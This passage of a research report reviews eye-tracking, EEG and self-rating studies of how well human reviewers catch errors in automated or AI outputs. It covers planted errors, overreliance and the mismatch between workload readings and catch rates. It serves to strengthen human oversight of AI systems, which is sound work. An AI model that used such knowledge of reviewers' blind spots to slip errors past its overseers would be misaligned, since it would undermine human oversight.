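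### Why 80% precision can mean one correct flag in five

In a test with planted errors, the experimenter knows where every error is and can apply the rule directly. A system that alerts people to misses during ordinary work would have to recognise them from gaze alone, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Li, Li and Lyu trained classifiers to sort warnings into the four categories of their rule. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its precision, the share of warnings put in a category that belonged there, averaged about 80% over the four categories.

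Part of this success follows from how the categories were defined. The classifiers' inputs included the number of times each student fixated on the warning, and a warning counted as unviewed if it had no fixations. Several classifiers therefore achieved perfect scores for that category. The best precision any classifier achieved was 69% for misread warnings and 64% for correctly recorded ones.

The more serious limitation is that Li, Li and Lyu balanced the data. They used 108 unviewed, 109 unnoticed and 95 misread warnings, but only 109 of the well over 4,000 that the students recorded correctly. Balancing is a reasonable way to train a classifier, but the resulting precision doesn't apply to ordinary conditions, where unnoticed warnings are rare.

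The table shows how a hypothetical classifier would perform on the balanced sample and on all 4,914 warnings. The classifier finds 80% of the unnoticed warnings and wrongly flags 7% of the others.

| | Balanced sample | All warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed warnings | 109 | 109 |
| Other warnings | 312 | 4,805 |
| Correct flags | 87 | 87 |
| False flags | 22 | 336 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 21% |

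The classifier is equally good in both columns, but when all the warnings are included, only about one flag in five is right. Li, Li and Lyu's random forest did slightly better on unnoticed warnings, finding 77% of them with a precision of 85%, but by the same arithmetic, only about one in four of its flags would be right at the real frequencies. If an AI system makes few errors, unnoticed errors will be rarer still. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore a classifier that keeps sending them back to passages with nothing wrong.

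*Beyond the Gaze* reports a higher figure, 93.13% accuracy for the four outcomes in its table. Because there were few unnoticed labels, the researchers added synthetic cases, made by blending similar real ones. The accuracy equals 217 correct answers out of 233, which is a fifth of the 1,164 cases that result from topping up all four groups to 291. A fifth of the real cases would be only 84, so the test set probably contained synthetic cases, which are easier to classify than new real cases because they resemble the training data.

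A later analysis of the same 421 cases shows how difficult the task is without such help. In the doctoral thesis *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics* (2026), Li, the first author of both studies, tried to predict misses from the five seconds before each label turned red. Random forests were 65% to 69% accurate, depending on which gaze measures they used, and identified no misses. Always predicting that the person would look at the label and respond would also have been 69% accurate.

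When Li used ten overlapping five-second windows before each alert instead of one, accuracy rose to 78% and the random forest found about a third of the misses. Even these figures may be too high, because neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds and may have been split between the training and test data.

### Looking longer can mean success or failure

In the studies of warnings and red labels, people only had to notice something that had appeared on the screen. In Navia and colleagues' study, 24 novices had to work out that two or more aircraft were on course to come too close, which is more like finding an error in a text. Each novice worked through six 16-minute scenarios, which combined six or twelve aircraft with three levels of complexity. The more complex scenarios had, for example, more crossing routes and more aircraft changing height.

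Navia and colleagues' eye measures look like better indicators of average workload in the paper's abstract than in its results. They write that blink rate and pupil size accounted for up to 94% of the variance in workload. But pupils were barely wider with twelve aircraft than with six (3.44 against 3.41 mm), and complexity had no significant effect on pupil size.

The 94% appears to come from a rank correlation of −0.94 between blinks and workload ratings. It was calculated by averaging the results of all 24 people in each scenario and ranking the six averages. Scenarios with higher workload ratings had fewer blinks, except for one pair of scenarios next to each other in the ranking. The 94% is not a share of variance. Squaring the correlation would give 88%, but even that would describe only the ranks of six group averages, not how well blinks track one person's workload from minute to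 minute.

The analysis of individual conflicts is more useful for understanding misses. It covered two conflicts, an easy one involving two aircraft and a hard one involving three. Both began at the start of the most complex scenario, which had twelve aircraft.

| | Easy, solved | Easy, unsolved | Hard, solved | Hard, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 8 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Average time spent looking at the aircraft involved | 35.7 s | 16.1 s | 68.6 s | 81.5 s |
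| Average number of instructions given | 1.00 | 0.06 | 2.15 | 0.73 |

In the easy conflict, people who solved the problem looked at the two aircraft for more than twice as long as those who didn't. Six of the eight solvers changed the height of the climbing aircraft, and none of the other 16 people did. Navia and colleagues conclude that those who failed hadn't detected the conflict, which is plausible because those people gave almost no instructions. But the solvers may have looked longer partly because they had already noticed the conflict and kept looking at the aircraft while they fixed it. In a statistical model that included both looking time and height changes, only the height changes predicted success.

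The people who missed the conflict still looked at the two aircraft for 16 seconds on average, so a rule based on a single fixation would put most of them in the "looked at" category. To detect the conflict, they had to compare the aircraft's heights and courses, not just look at each aircraft at some point. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a date in the output and a different date in the source two minutes later may not notice the mismatch. It may therefore be useful to record whether the reviewer's gaze moved directly between the two passages, as well as whether they looked at both.

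In the hard conflict, people who failed looked longer than those who succeeded (81.5 versus 68.6 seconds). This difference wasn't significant by itself, but longer looking did predict failure in a model that also included the number of instructions. Navia and colleagues infer that most people noticed the conflict but some couldn't plan a solution for three aircraft at once. If so, these failures would be more like misjudging an error than failing to notice it.

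The paper is inconsistent about how many people solved the hard conflict. The text gives 11 people, or 44%, but the results table lists 13 who solved it and 11 who didn't. Out of 24 people, 11 would be 46% and 13 would be 54%, so 44% matches neither count. Because there was only one conflict at each difficulty level, it is also unclear whether difficulty caused the different patterns or whether they were specific to these two conflicts. People also had to divide their attention between the conflicts, since anyone watching the three aircraft in one was not watching the two in the other.

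The time a reviewer spent looking at a missed error can help explain why they missed it. If they normally spend six seconds on a sentence of that length, one second suggests that they skimmed it. Fifteen seconds suggests that they suspected a problem but couldn't resolve it, or that they had trouble understanding the sentence. Whether they marked the passage or checked the source helps distinguish suspicion from confusion.

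### The P300 and missed alarms

Gaze shows little about whether someone has noticed what they are looking at, so researchers have also tried EEG. An event-related potential is the brief EEG response to a single event, such as a tone. One part of it, the P300, is a positive peak that usually appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event that matters for the person's task. This peak is smaller when the person's attention is elsewhere.

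The P300 is only a few microvolts high, less than the background activity in the EEG, so researchers average the responses to many events. The background is different each time and mostly cancels out. Averaging divides it by the square root of the number of events, so a background of 10 microvolts for a single event falls to 2 microvolts after 25 events and 1 microvolt after 100.

*Inattentional Deafness in Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* (Giraudet, Berenger and colleagues, 2014) measured the P300 in 36 students. The students guided a simulated aircraft along a corridor and clicked on other aircraft when a visual alert appeared, while also hearing a series of tones. Four in five tones were low, and the students could ignore them. The rest were higher and served as alarms, and the students had to press a button when they heard one.

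The students failed to report 4.6% of the alarms during the control task, compared with 1% when they only listened. The average P300 was 2.55 microvolts during the task and 4.57 microvolts during listening alone. In the abstract, Giraudet and colleagues attribute the smaller P300 to the missed alarms. But their analysis compares all the alarms in each condition and does not separate missed alarms from caught ones. The students caught over 95% of the alarms during the task, so most of the smaller responses must have come from alarms they noticed.

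The P300 also did not change significantly when the simulation ran faster, even though the students rated the faster version as more demanding and the share of height instructions they carried out correctly fell from 96% to 85%. The number of missed alarms did not change significantly either. Giraudet and colleagues suggest that the students kept up with the tones by giving them more attention, possibly leaving less for the aircraft.

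People miss more tones when the main task is harder. In Causse and colleagues' version of the same simulation, students had to calculate the aircraft's headings themselves and missed 28.8% of the alarms with one aircraft to guide and 46.2% with two. Some of this increase could be due to tiredness, because the second aircraft always arrived halfway through. Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues found in *P300 event-related potential as an indicator of inattentional deafness?* that people missed more than 31% of tones under high load. Their P300 was much smaller, but an earlier response to sound, the N100, was unaffected. This suggests that the brain processed the sound normally at first and attention failed later, which would make the missed tones equivalent to unnoticed errors.

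To explain a particular miss, though, researchers would have to recognise the response to a single event. Causse and colleagues consider this difficult in realistic conditions because the signal is weak. Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020), in *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, tried it with aircrew. They trained a classifier on each person's responses to relevant and irrelevant tones, and it was right 86% of the time. They then used it to judge whether 21 of the aircrew had treated radio messages and alerts in a flight simulator as relevant. Adding this information to a computer model of the pilots' behaviour raised the model's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

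This improvement is less impressive than it seems, because the new model's score could only go up. The original model predicted a correct response to every event, but pilots failed to respond correctly in 58 of 210 cases. (Klaproth and colleagues also give the number as 48, but only 58 fits the original model's accuracy of 72%.) Under the new model, a failure counted as correctly predicted if the classifier labelled the event as one the pilot had treated as irrelevant. The same label on an event that the pilot had handled correctly did not lower the score. The new model accounted for 30 of the 58 failures, and tossing a coin would have accounted for 29 on average.

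Klaproth and colleagues also compared the 22 events that pilots didn't respond to with the 36 that they responded to incorrectly. The classifier's output did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.31), so the results provide no evidence that EEG can separate unnoticed errors from misjudged ones.

### Adding tones to a review test

A planted error is a poor trigger for a P300 because the response has to be timed from the exact moment of an event, and a wrong date appears at the same time as the rest of the page. An eye tracker can record when the reviewer first looks at the date, but they move on to another word a fraction of a second later, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap. Probe tones avoid this problem by measuring the reviewer's spare attention instead.

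Tones can help researchers compare one time limit with another, but not find out why a reviewer missed a particular error. Suppose a tone sounds every 4.2 seconds, as in the slower of Giraudet and colleagues' scenarios, and one in five is a target. A reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each output then hears about two targets per output, or about 430 over 200 outputs. If the background is again 10 microvolts for a single tone, averaging over all the targets reduces it to about 0.5 microvolts. A 2-microvolt drop in the P300, similar to the one Giraudet and colleagues found, would then be easy to detect. But if the reviewer misses 18 errors, only about 39 targets fall within those outputs, and the remaining background is 1.6 microvolts, nearly as large as the drop.

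The tones also change the task. The reviewer has to listen, tell two sounds apart and press a button while reading, and may prioritize the tone task over the review, as the students may have done with their aircraft. Asking reviewers to ignore the tones would be less disruptive, but it would weaken the P300, which depends on the tones mattering to them. Using more kinds of tone would be more disruptive. *Busy and confused?*, a study of 60 people doing a simulated aviation task, cites evidence that a more complex mix of sounds can impair attention to alerts.

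A reviewer can miss a tone and still be checking well, for example because they are absorbed in comparing a contract with its source. Someone who has stopped checking may also respond to every tone. The experimenter should therefore tell reviewers that catching errors comes first, and play tones in only half of the blocks at each time limit. If reviewers catch fewer errors in the blocks with tones, the experimenter should estimate catch rates from the silent blocks alone.

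## Recognising when workload readings and oversight quality diverge

A workload index estimates how hard a reviewer is working, while the catch rate measures the share of errors they find. Reviewers can check well or poorly whether the index is high or low, so it isn't a safe way to judge their checking. An organisation might still prefer the index, because measuring the catch rate requires someone to put false information into the work.

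### Four combinations of workload and error-catching

The table gives the likely cause of each combination and a sign that can help confirm it. "High" and "low" are relative to the same reviewer's readings on other work. A low reading with many misses has two rows because it has two common causes.

| Workload reading | Planted errors | Likely cause | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mostly caught | Extra effort that preserves accuracy | The reviewer uses nearly all the available time and drops optional work, such as explaining rejections |
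| High | Often missed | Overload | Time runs out before the reviewer has read everything, and the catch rate recovers with a longer limit |
| Low | Mostly caught | Efficient skill | The reviewer moves quickly through correct passages but slows down at errors |
| Low | Often missed | Underload | Misses increase during a quiet session and fall after a break or a change of task |
| Low | Often missed | Overreliance | People who do the same cases without the AI's answer get them right |

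Extra effort can keep the catch rate steady as the work gets harder. The National Research Council points out that a controller's workload depends on both outside demands and how the controller responds to them. A reviewer whose time limit drops from 90 seconds to 68 can concentrate harder and ignore incoming messages. The index then rises while the catch rate stays the same. However, the reviewer may have little capacity left, so a further cut in time could cause overload. An experimenter can check this by adding a small demand, such as probe tones. If the reviewer starts to miss tones or errors, they were probably near their limit.

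A reviewer becomes overloaded when the necessary checks no longer fit into the time available, or when they require the reviewer to remember too much at once. An overloaded reviewer who is still trying will usually have a high workload reading, and many of the errors they miss will be in passages they never reached.

A low workload reading can also reflect efficient skill. An experienced reviewer of insurance claims may go straight to the three figures that are usually wrong. This takes less effort than reading everything twice, so a manager who responds to the low reading by adding work could make the checking worse. But such skill may cover only familiar errors. The experimenter should therefore look at the catch rate for each type of error, since a reviewer could find every wrong date but miss every omission.

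Underload and overreliance can both produce a low workload reading and many missed errors. An underloaded reviewer has too little to do, so their attention drifts. An overreliant reviewer may have plenty to do and save effort by accepting the AI's answers without checking them. If they put that effort into other tasks, their workload reading may even be high. Slowing the queue would make underload worse and wouldn't necessarily make an overreliant reviewer check more.

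### When a reviewer gives up

An overloaded reviewer may eventually stop trying to check everything and approve whatever looks plausible. Their workload can then fall just as their performance drops sharply. The invented results below illustrate this for one reviewer.

| Time limit, as a share of normal time | Workload index | Catch rate | Average share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.40 | 86% | – |
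| 75% | 0.55 | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 68% | 98% |
| 33% | 0.45 | 30% | 40% |

The workload index rose steadily as the time limit tightened, until the reviewer gave up. At the tightest limit, the index was nearly the same as with no limit, although the catch rate had fallen by 56 percentage points. The correlation between the index and the catch rate across the four levels was only about 0.09, so an experimenter who looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that the index contains no information.

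The last column shows reviewers deciding after 40% of a very short limit, so they are not running out of time. Their low catch rate also rules out the possibility that they are checking well at high speed.

Group averages can hide this pattern. Suppose that at the tightest time limit, eight reviewers give up and have an index of 0.45, while eight others keep trying and have an index of 0.95. The average is 0.70, but no reviewer has an index near that value. The experimenter should plot the index and catch rate for each reviewer before averaging them.

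### Accepting a wrong answer with less effort

Automation can reduce workload and improve results while it works, but leave people worse at catching its failures. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with software that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. The simulation used "free flight", in which pilots choose their own routes and are mainly responsible for keeping apart, and controllers step in only when aircraft get too close. In the first experiment, reliable software improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the software was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

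The reduction in workload comes from the experiment with reliable software, so it doesn't show that the controllers who missed the conflict had low workload. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) provide better evidence in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, because they measured workload and errors in the same people.

Their 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify it and order the right repair. They also had two smaller tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. One group of 14 worked without help throughout. Three other groups of 14 did the first 40-minute block without help and the next three blocks with a computer aid that diagnosed each fault. For one of these groups, the aid also recommended what to do, and for another it carried out the response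 once the student approved it. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid correctly diagnosed the first 18 faults, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

While the aid was reliable, students who used it identified nearly 100% of the faults, compared with 91% for those working without it. NASA-TLX workload ratings fell in all four groups, and fell most in the group with the most automated aid. When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who used it accepted its diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

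Until the nineteenth fault, an observer would have seen lower workload and almost perfect results, and could reasonably have put these students in the "efficient skill" row of the table. It became clear that many of them were not checking effectively only when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Even with that fault included, the aided groups were more accurate overall. They were correct on about 98% of the 19 faults, assuming every student who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the right one. That accuracy is good for a life-support system, but it doesn't measure oversight well because nearly all of it came from the aid.

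Workload also did not indicate which group was most likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Workload fell furthest in the group with the most automated aid, where five of the 14 students accepted the diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other two aided groups. These differences are too small to rank the groups, but they do not support the idea that the group with the lowest workload relied most on the aid.

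Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened them all, but Manzey and colleagues suspect that some had looked at the readings without noticing what they showed. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had with earlier faults, while those who accepted it kept their usual pace. In AI review, slowing down at an error may be a better sign of checking than the number of source passages a reviewer opens.

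In a second experiment, with 88 students, half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid made a mistake at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

This is a problem for tests with many planted errors, because reviewers who catch the first few know that the AI makes mistakes and may then rely on it less than they would at work. The first planted error is therefore the most informative about overreliance. It should come after a long run of correct outputs, and the experimenter should analyse it separately. Each reviewer has only one first error, so the test needs many reviewers. Even with the 42 students who used the aid, the 95% confidence interval for the share who accepted the wrong diagnosis runs from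 about 29% to 58%.

### A trial that adjusted automation to controllers' vigilance

If low vigilance makes people poor supervisors, a system could respond to a low reading by giving them more to do. Di Flumeri and colleagues tested this with the EEG vigilance index described earlier.

The 14 participants were professional Italian controllers, all men, with an average age of 45. They supervised simulated arrivals and departures based on real traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute session. Each controller did one session with automation fixed at a high level and one with adaptive automation, in random order. At the high level, the computer resolved conflicts, and the researchers told the controllers to step in only if aircraft were in danger of getting too close.

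In the adaptive session, the system checked the index every five minutes. It switched to low automation if the index had been mostly low, and switched back if the index had been mostly high. Under low automation, controllers had to accept incoming aircraft themselves, resolve conflicts, manage a larger sector and answer questions about the traffic. The screen also highlighted possible conflicts and any aircraft that the controller had not looked at for some time.

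| Measure | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance index | 0.42 | 0.51 | p = 0.002 |
| Fall in the index from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% | Not tested |
| Share of the session classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% | p = 0.002 |
| Fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | p = 0.034 |
| Overall NASA-TLX workload | 38 | 43 | Not significant |

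The index was clearly higher with adaptive automation, but the trial can't show whether the controllers became better supervisors. Di Flumeri and colleagues explain that they could not measure performance, because highly automated traffic required no manual actions to score. Their abstract nonetheless lists performance measures among the results that support the system. They could have measured performance by making the automation miss one conflict in each session, as a planted error, and recording whether the controller noticed.

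The eye data are also ambiguous. Di Flumeri and colleagues intended to treat more fixations per second as a sign of greater vigilance, but the controllers made more fixations in the less vigilant condition. The researchers suggested that these were short, undirected glances, and that fewer, longer fixations reflected more careful attention. This may be true, but they proposed it to explain an unexpected result. They also couldn't test it properly, because the software recorded times only in whole seconds and couldn't distinguish between fixations shorter than a second.

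Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with adaptive automation (p = 0.045). The display could explain this, since low automation required them to accept new aircraft and highlighted the ones they had ignored. The *fixed* session is a fairer test of the index because its display never changed. In that session, controllers took an average of about four seconds to look at new aircraft when the index was high and five when it was low, but this difference wasn't significant. With only 14 people, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of one second, so the result is inconclusive.

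In questionnaires, controllers reported somewhat fewer distracting thoughts and somewhat higher workload with adaptive automation, but these differences were not significant. Higher workload would fit the system's purpose, which was to make people do more.

Finally, as Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge, the trial had no condition in which automation changed at random times. Controllers who regularly have to take over some of the work may stay more alert whether or not an EEG reading determines when they do so. A further trial could test this by replaying one controller's pattern of switches to another. Both would do the same amount of manual work, but only the first would get it in response to their own readings. Ideally, an independent team would run this test, because BrainSigns has a commercial interest in the method.

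### What Hilburn's studies found

In an earlier experiment, the psychologist Brian Hilburn, working with Raja Parasuraman and Mustapha Mouloua, did test the timing of help. In an hour-long flight simulation, 24 pilots steered, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated engine-monitoring system. Steering was difficult for the first and last 20 minutes and easy in between.

One group of eight pilots got help with steering in the difficult periods and took over the engine task for ten minutes in the easy one. A second group had the timing reversed, with steering help when workload was low and the extra manual task when it was high. A third group had neither change. The first group did better on all three tasks and rated their workload lower than the other groups did. They also detected more automation failures, and this advantage lasted after the engine task returned to automatic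 control. The second group did not do significantly better than the third.

This supports the idea behind adaptive automation and, unlike the controllers' trial, includes evidence about detection. But the researchers scheduled the changes according to the known difficulty of the task, not brain or eye readings. If an organisation already knows when its reviewers are busy, scheduling changes in advance might work as well as using EEG.

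Hilburn's air traffic simulations at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the 1990s addressed the separate problem of whether bodily measures agree with controllers' own ratings. In one study, controllers had smaller pupils and higher heart rate variability when software detected conflicts and suggested solutions. Heart rate variability, the irregularity of the intervals between heartbeats, tends to fall as people work harder, so both measures suggested that the software had reduced workload. The controllers also responded sooner when an aircraft failed to confirm an instruction, but they rated their workload as higher with the software.

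These controllers would count as having good detection, but the bodily readings would put their workload as low, while their own ratings would put it as high. The two measures may differ because the controllers assumed that more tools meant more work. They also remained responsible for the traffic, so they may have felt obliged to check the software's suggestions.

In another simulation, controllers supervised either conventional traffic or free flight. Their pupils were about 7% wider in heavy traffic than in light traffic, and their ratings of effort rose too. But the two measures diverged when aircraft announced their manoeuvres in advance. Pupil size suggested that announcements lowered workload, although this was only a trend, while in heavy traffic the controllers reported less workload without them. Perhaps they had less information to process without announcements, even though the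 aircraft were harder to predict. If so, low ratings could reflect missing information rather than an easier job.

Hilburn also found a possible upper limit on the workload that pupil size can measure. In a study of software that advises on descent paths, the controllers' bodily signs of workload were lowest when the software was available only in heavy traffic. But during heavy traffic, pupils were about equally wide whether the controllers always had the software or never had it. If their pupils had widened as much as mental effort could make them, pupil size would not reflect any remaining difference in workload.

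### Why better performance can feel harder

Psychologists call it a dissociation when people do better on the version of a task they find harder. In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Wickens and Yeh (1988) argue that this happens because performance and felt workload depend on partly different things.

In their theory, performance depends on how much mental capacity a person devotes to their tasks, how efficiently they use it, and how far those tasks compete for the same kind of capacity. Felt workload depends on how much capacity they devote and how much they must hold in working memory, the short-term store for information in use. The theory predicts different effects from different changes to a reviewer's job.

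- **A bonus for each error caught.** The reviewer invests more effort, so they catch more errors and feel more loaded. This is a dissociation.
- **The source passage next to the output.** The reviewer has less to remember, so they catch more errors and feel less loaded. Workload and performance agree.
- **A colleague talking in the background.** Listening and reading both require language, so they compete. The catch rate may fall considerably even if the reviewer isn't trying any harder and doesn't feel much more loaded.

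An employer that chose whichever arrangement gave the lowest workload would therefore reject the bonus, although it improved oversight.

The doctoral dissertation *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* adds that felt workload mainly reflects the demands of perceiving and thinking. Retyping a correction, for example, might slow a reviewer down without raising their workload rating much, so the rating would be a poor guide to how many outputs they could review in an hour.

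Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews, who study workload, add a further category called insensitivity, in which either workload or performance changes while the other stays the same. If workload rises and the catch rate doesn't change, the reviewer may be maintaining accuracy through extra effort. If the catch rate falls and the workload rating doesn't change, the reviewer may not realise they are doing worse.

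The theory explains ratings, but EEG and pupil size can have the same weakness because they also respond to effort, even though people can't easily misreport them. For example, a bonus could raise a reviewer's frontal theta and widen their pupils while they catch more errors.

### Why workload measures disagree with one another

If workload were a single quantity, someone with an unusually high reading on one measure would tend to have high readings on others. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, looked for this pattern in 150 people operating a simulated unmanned vehicle. In four scenarios, participants watched for threats, for changes in the scene, or for both. The researchers recorded EEG, heart activity, eye movements and two measures of blood supply to the brain, and asked participants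 to rate their workload.

Several of the measures responded to differences in difficulty. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for common influences behind scores that rise and fall together. They found no general workload factor, only several separate factors, each linked to just one of the body's response systems. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) likewise conclude in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* that general workload is not well defined, and they advise particular caution when measuring an individual.

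Two measures can both respond to difficulty without agreeing. The invented example below shows how four reviewers' readings might change when their work gets harder.

| Reviewer | Increase in pupil diameter | Increase in frontal theta |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 mm | 10% |
| B | 0.02 mm | 30% |
| C | 0.06 mm | 10% |
| D | 0.06 mm | 30% |

Both measures rise in every reviewer, so either could show that the work had become harder for the group. But the correlation between the two increases across reviewers is zero. A manager who wanted to relieve the two most heavily loaded reviewers would choose C and D based on pupil size, but B and D based on theta. A measure can therefore be reliable enough to compare two time limits but not to decide which person needs help.

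There is a good case for the common view that the measures disagree because they capture different things, and that none of them has to be wrong. The National Research Council notes that researchers have used "mental workload" to mean the demands of a task, the effort a person makes, their performance, the state of their body, or how much effort they feel they are making. A reviewer could easily be high on one and low on another. In Hilburn's study of conflict software, the controllers may have needed less effort to detect problems while also feeling that they had more to supervise.

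According to *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, poor measurement may also contribute to the disagreement but can't fully explain it. The paper considers two ways forward. Researchers could stop asking whether a scale measures "true" workload and use it only if it predicts an outcome that matters. Or they could identify the separate factors that influence ratings, such as how people regulate their own effort. For AI review, the first approach is the better place to start because researchers can already test whether ratings predict if reviewers catch planted errors.

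If the measures capture different things, combining them into a single index can discard useful information. Reviewers B and C would get the same score if the experimenter put pupil size and theta on a common scale and averaged them, even though the two reviewers reacted to the harder work in opposite ways. Reporting each measure separately is better, at least until there is evidence that a combination predicts missed errors better than the individual measures do.

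The reply that the two "measure different things" can also become an excuse, because it can explain any disagreement once the results are known. It is easy to reinterpret a measure after seeing the results, as Di Flumeri and colleagues did when the controllers made more fixations in the less vigilant condition. Before a review test, the experimenter should therefore write down what each measure is supposed to reflect, which way it should move at each time limit, and what result would count against that prediction. For example, the experimenter might predict that pupils will widen until reviewers give up and then narrow. Pupils that keep widening while reviewers catch far fewer errors and decide earlier and earlier would count against this.

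## Adapting the measures to AI advice and AI-written material

Most of the evidence so far comes from people watching aircraft or supervising machines. Fewer experiments have people work with AI. In some, the AI gives advice on a question the person could also answer alone, such as whether a claim is true. In others, the person reads something an AI supposedly wrote, such as computer code. Reviewing AI outputs is usually more like reading code, but the experiments that include wrong outputs mostly use advice.

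### Eye movements when the advice is wrong

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, asked 54 people to judge whether factual claims were true. Each person read 12 claims with supporting evidence: four without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with wrong advice. The paper mentions no time limit. An eye tracker recorded gaze and pupil size, and people rated their confidence and mental load from 1 to 7 after each claim.

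| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Average confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Average mental load | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

Every claim was either true or false, so anyone who rejected wrong advice answered correctly. People rejected 82% of the wrong advice and 23% of the correct advice, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.65. But if they had ignored the advice and answered as they did without it, the rates would have been almost the same, at 78% and 22%. The advice made people more confident, even when it was wrong, but didn't change their answers much. They had little reason to rely on the AI, because half of its advice was wrong and the evidence was on the screen. People would be much more tempted to rely on a system that is wrong once in 500 outputs.

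People looked at the evidence more when the advice was wrong than when it was correct, probably because the mismatch made them check. Comparisons with the no-advice condition are harder to interpret, because the screen then had no advice panel. With fewer places to look, people would probably spend more time on the evidence even if they weren't checking it more carefully.

Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on the eye data to predict whether an answer was correct, and tested them on people left out of the training. Most of the classifiers were right about 79% of the time, which is about what always predicting "correct" would achieve, because about 79% of the answers were correct. The researchers conclude from this accuracy that eye tracking can predict correctness fairly reliably, but for classifiers trained on all the claims, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

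The results for mental load matter more for a workload index. A random forest distinguished high from low load with an AUC of 0.68 without advice, 0.58 with correct advice and 0.61 with wrong advice. Five of the other six classifiers also did worse with either kind of advice than without it. Some of this may be noise, since each person saw only four claims of each kind. Sun and colleagues also didn't test whether a classifier trained on claims without advice works on claims with advice, which an organisation would need to know if it calibrated an index on ordinary reading and then used it on AI-assisted work.

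In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) studied people who followed an AI's instructions step by step. In the second of two experiments, 18 people wore augmented reality headsets while they mixed coloured liquids on a laboratory machine. The headsets displayed a language-model assistant and a correct manual. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps. The thesis describes no deadline for individual steps.

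Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction, and together they followed 21 of the 54. Workload ratings did not identify who would be misled, averaging 8.5 out of 20 among people who followed a wrong instruction and 8.1 among those who followed none. The total time people spent looking at the manual was also nearly uncorrelated with how many wrong instructions they followed (a rank correlation of −0.10), although with 18 people only a correlation stronger than about 0.47 would have been significant. The areas of interest were also very coarse, covering the whole manual and the whole chat window, so someone could study the manual for five minutes without looking at the step that the assistant had got wrong.

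People who reported more trust in the AI after the first task had followed more wrong instructions, so Rejc treats trust as a predictor of overreliance. But trust was similar before the task, at 3.14 out of 5 for those who went on to follow a wrong instruction and 2.98 for the others. Afterwards it was 2.92 and 2.17. Noticing the errors may have lowered people's trust, so low trust may have resulted from good checking rather than caused it.

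### EEG responses to AI advice

Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, directly tested whether people accept more wrong advice when their workload is high. They used 32 wet electrodes to record EEG from 34 people making easier and harder decisions with AI recommendations. People relied on the AI appropriately when workload was low, but tended to rely on it too much when workload was high. Explanations of the AI's recommendations made no significant difference in either case.

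Two of their measures, relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, compare a person's answers before and after advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI's answer is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they abandon a wrong first answer when the AI's answer is right. Suppose someone gets wrong advice on 40 questions and accepts it on 16. If they first answered 30 of the 40 correctly and kept 24 of those answers, their relative self-reliance is 80%. The AI misled them on only six of the 16 questions, because they had already answered the other ten incorrectly before seeing its advice.

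The study doesn't show that high workload caused the overreliance, because harder decisions both raise workload and make wrong advice harder to recognise. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the questions the same and raising workload another way, such as with a deadline or a second task.

In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) measured how the brain responds when an AI disagrees with a person. They recorded 64-electrode EEG from 34 people over 560 trials. In each trial, a person had two seconds to judge whether a face was real or AI-generated. An answer presented as an AI's appeared 0.3 seconds after theirs. The researchers programmed this answer to disagree with the person's in 25% of trials, regardless of which answer was right. Disagreement produced a larger late positive response,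 related to the P300, than agreement did. The difference was about 3 microvolts at 0.7 seconds.

This response does not show that someone has caught an error. People were right about half the time, as if guessing. The AI's answers were based on theirs, so it was also right about half the time, and when it disagreed with them, it was as likely to be right as wrong. Disagreements were also a third as common as agreements, and rare events tend to produce a larger P300 anyway. Roeder and colleagues asked people to rate the AI's reliability but did not test whether they could catch its mistakes. In an assessment published with the paper, the editors of the journal *eLife* called it useful but judged its theoretical framework and design incomplete.

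### AI advice under time pressure

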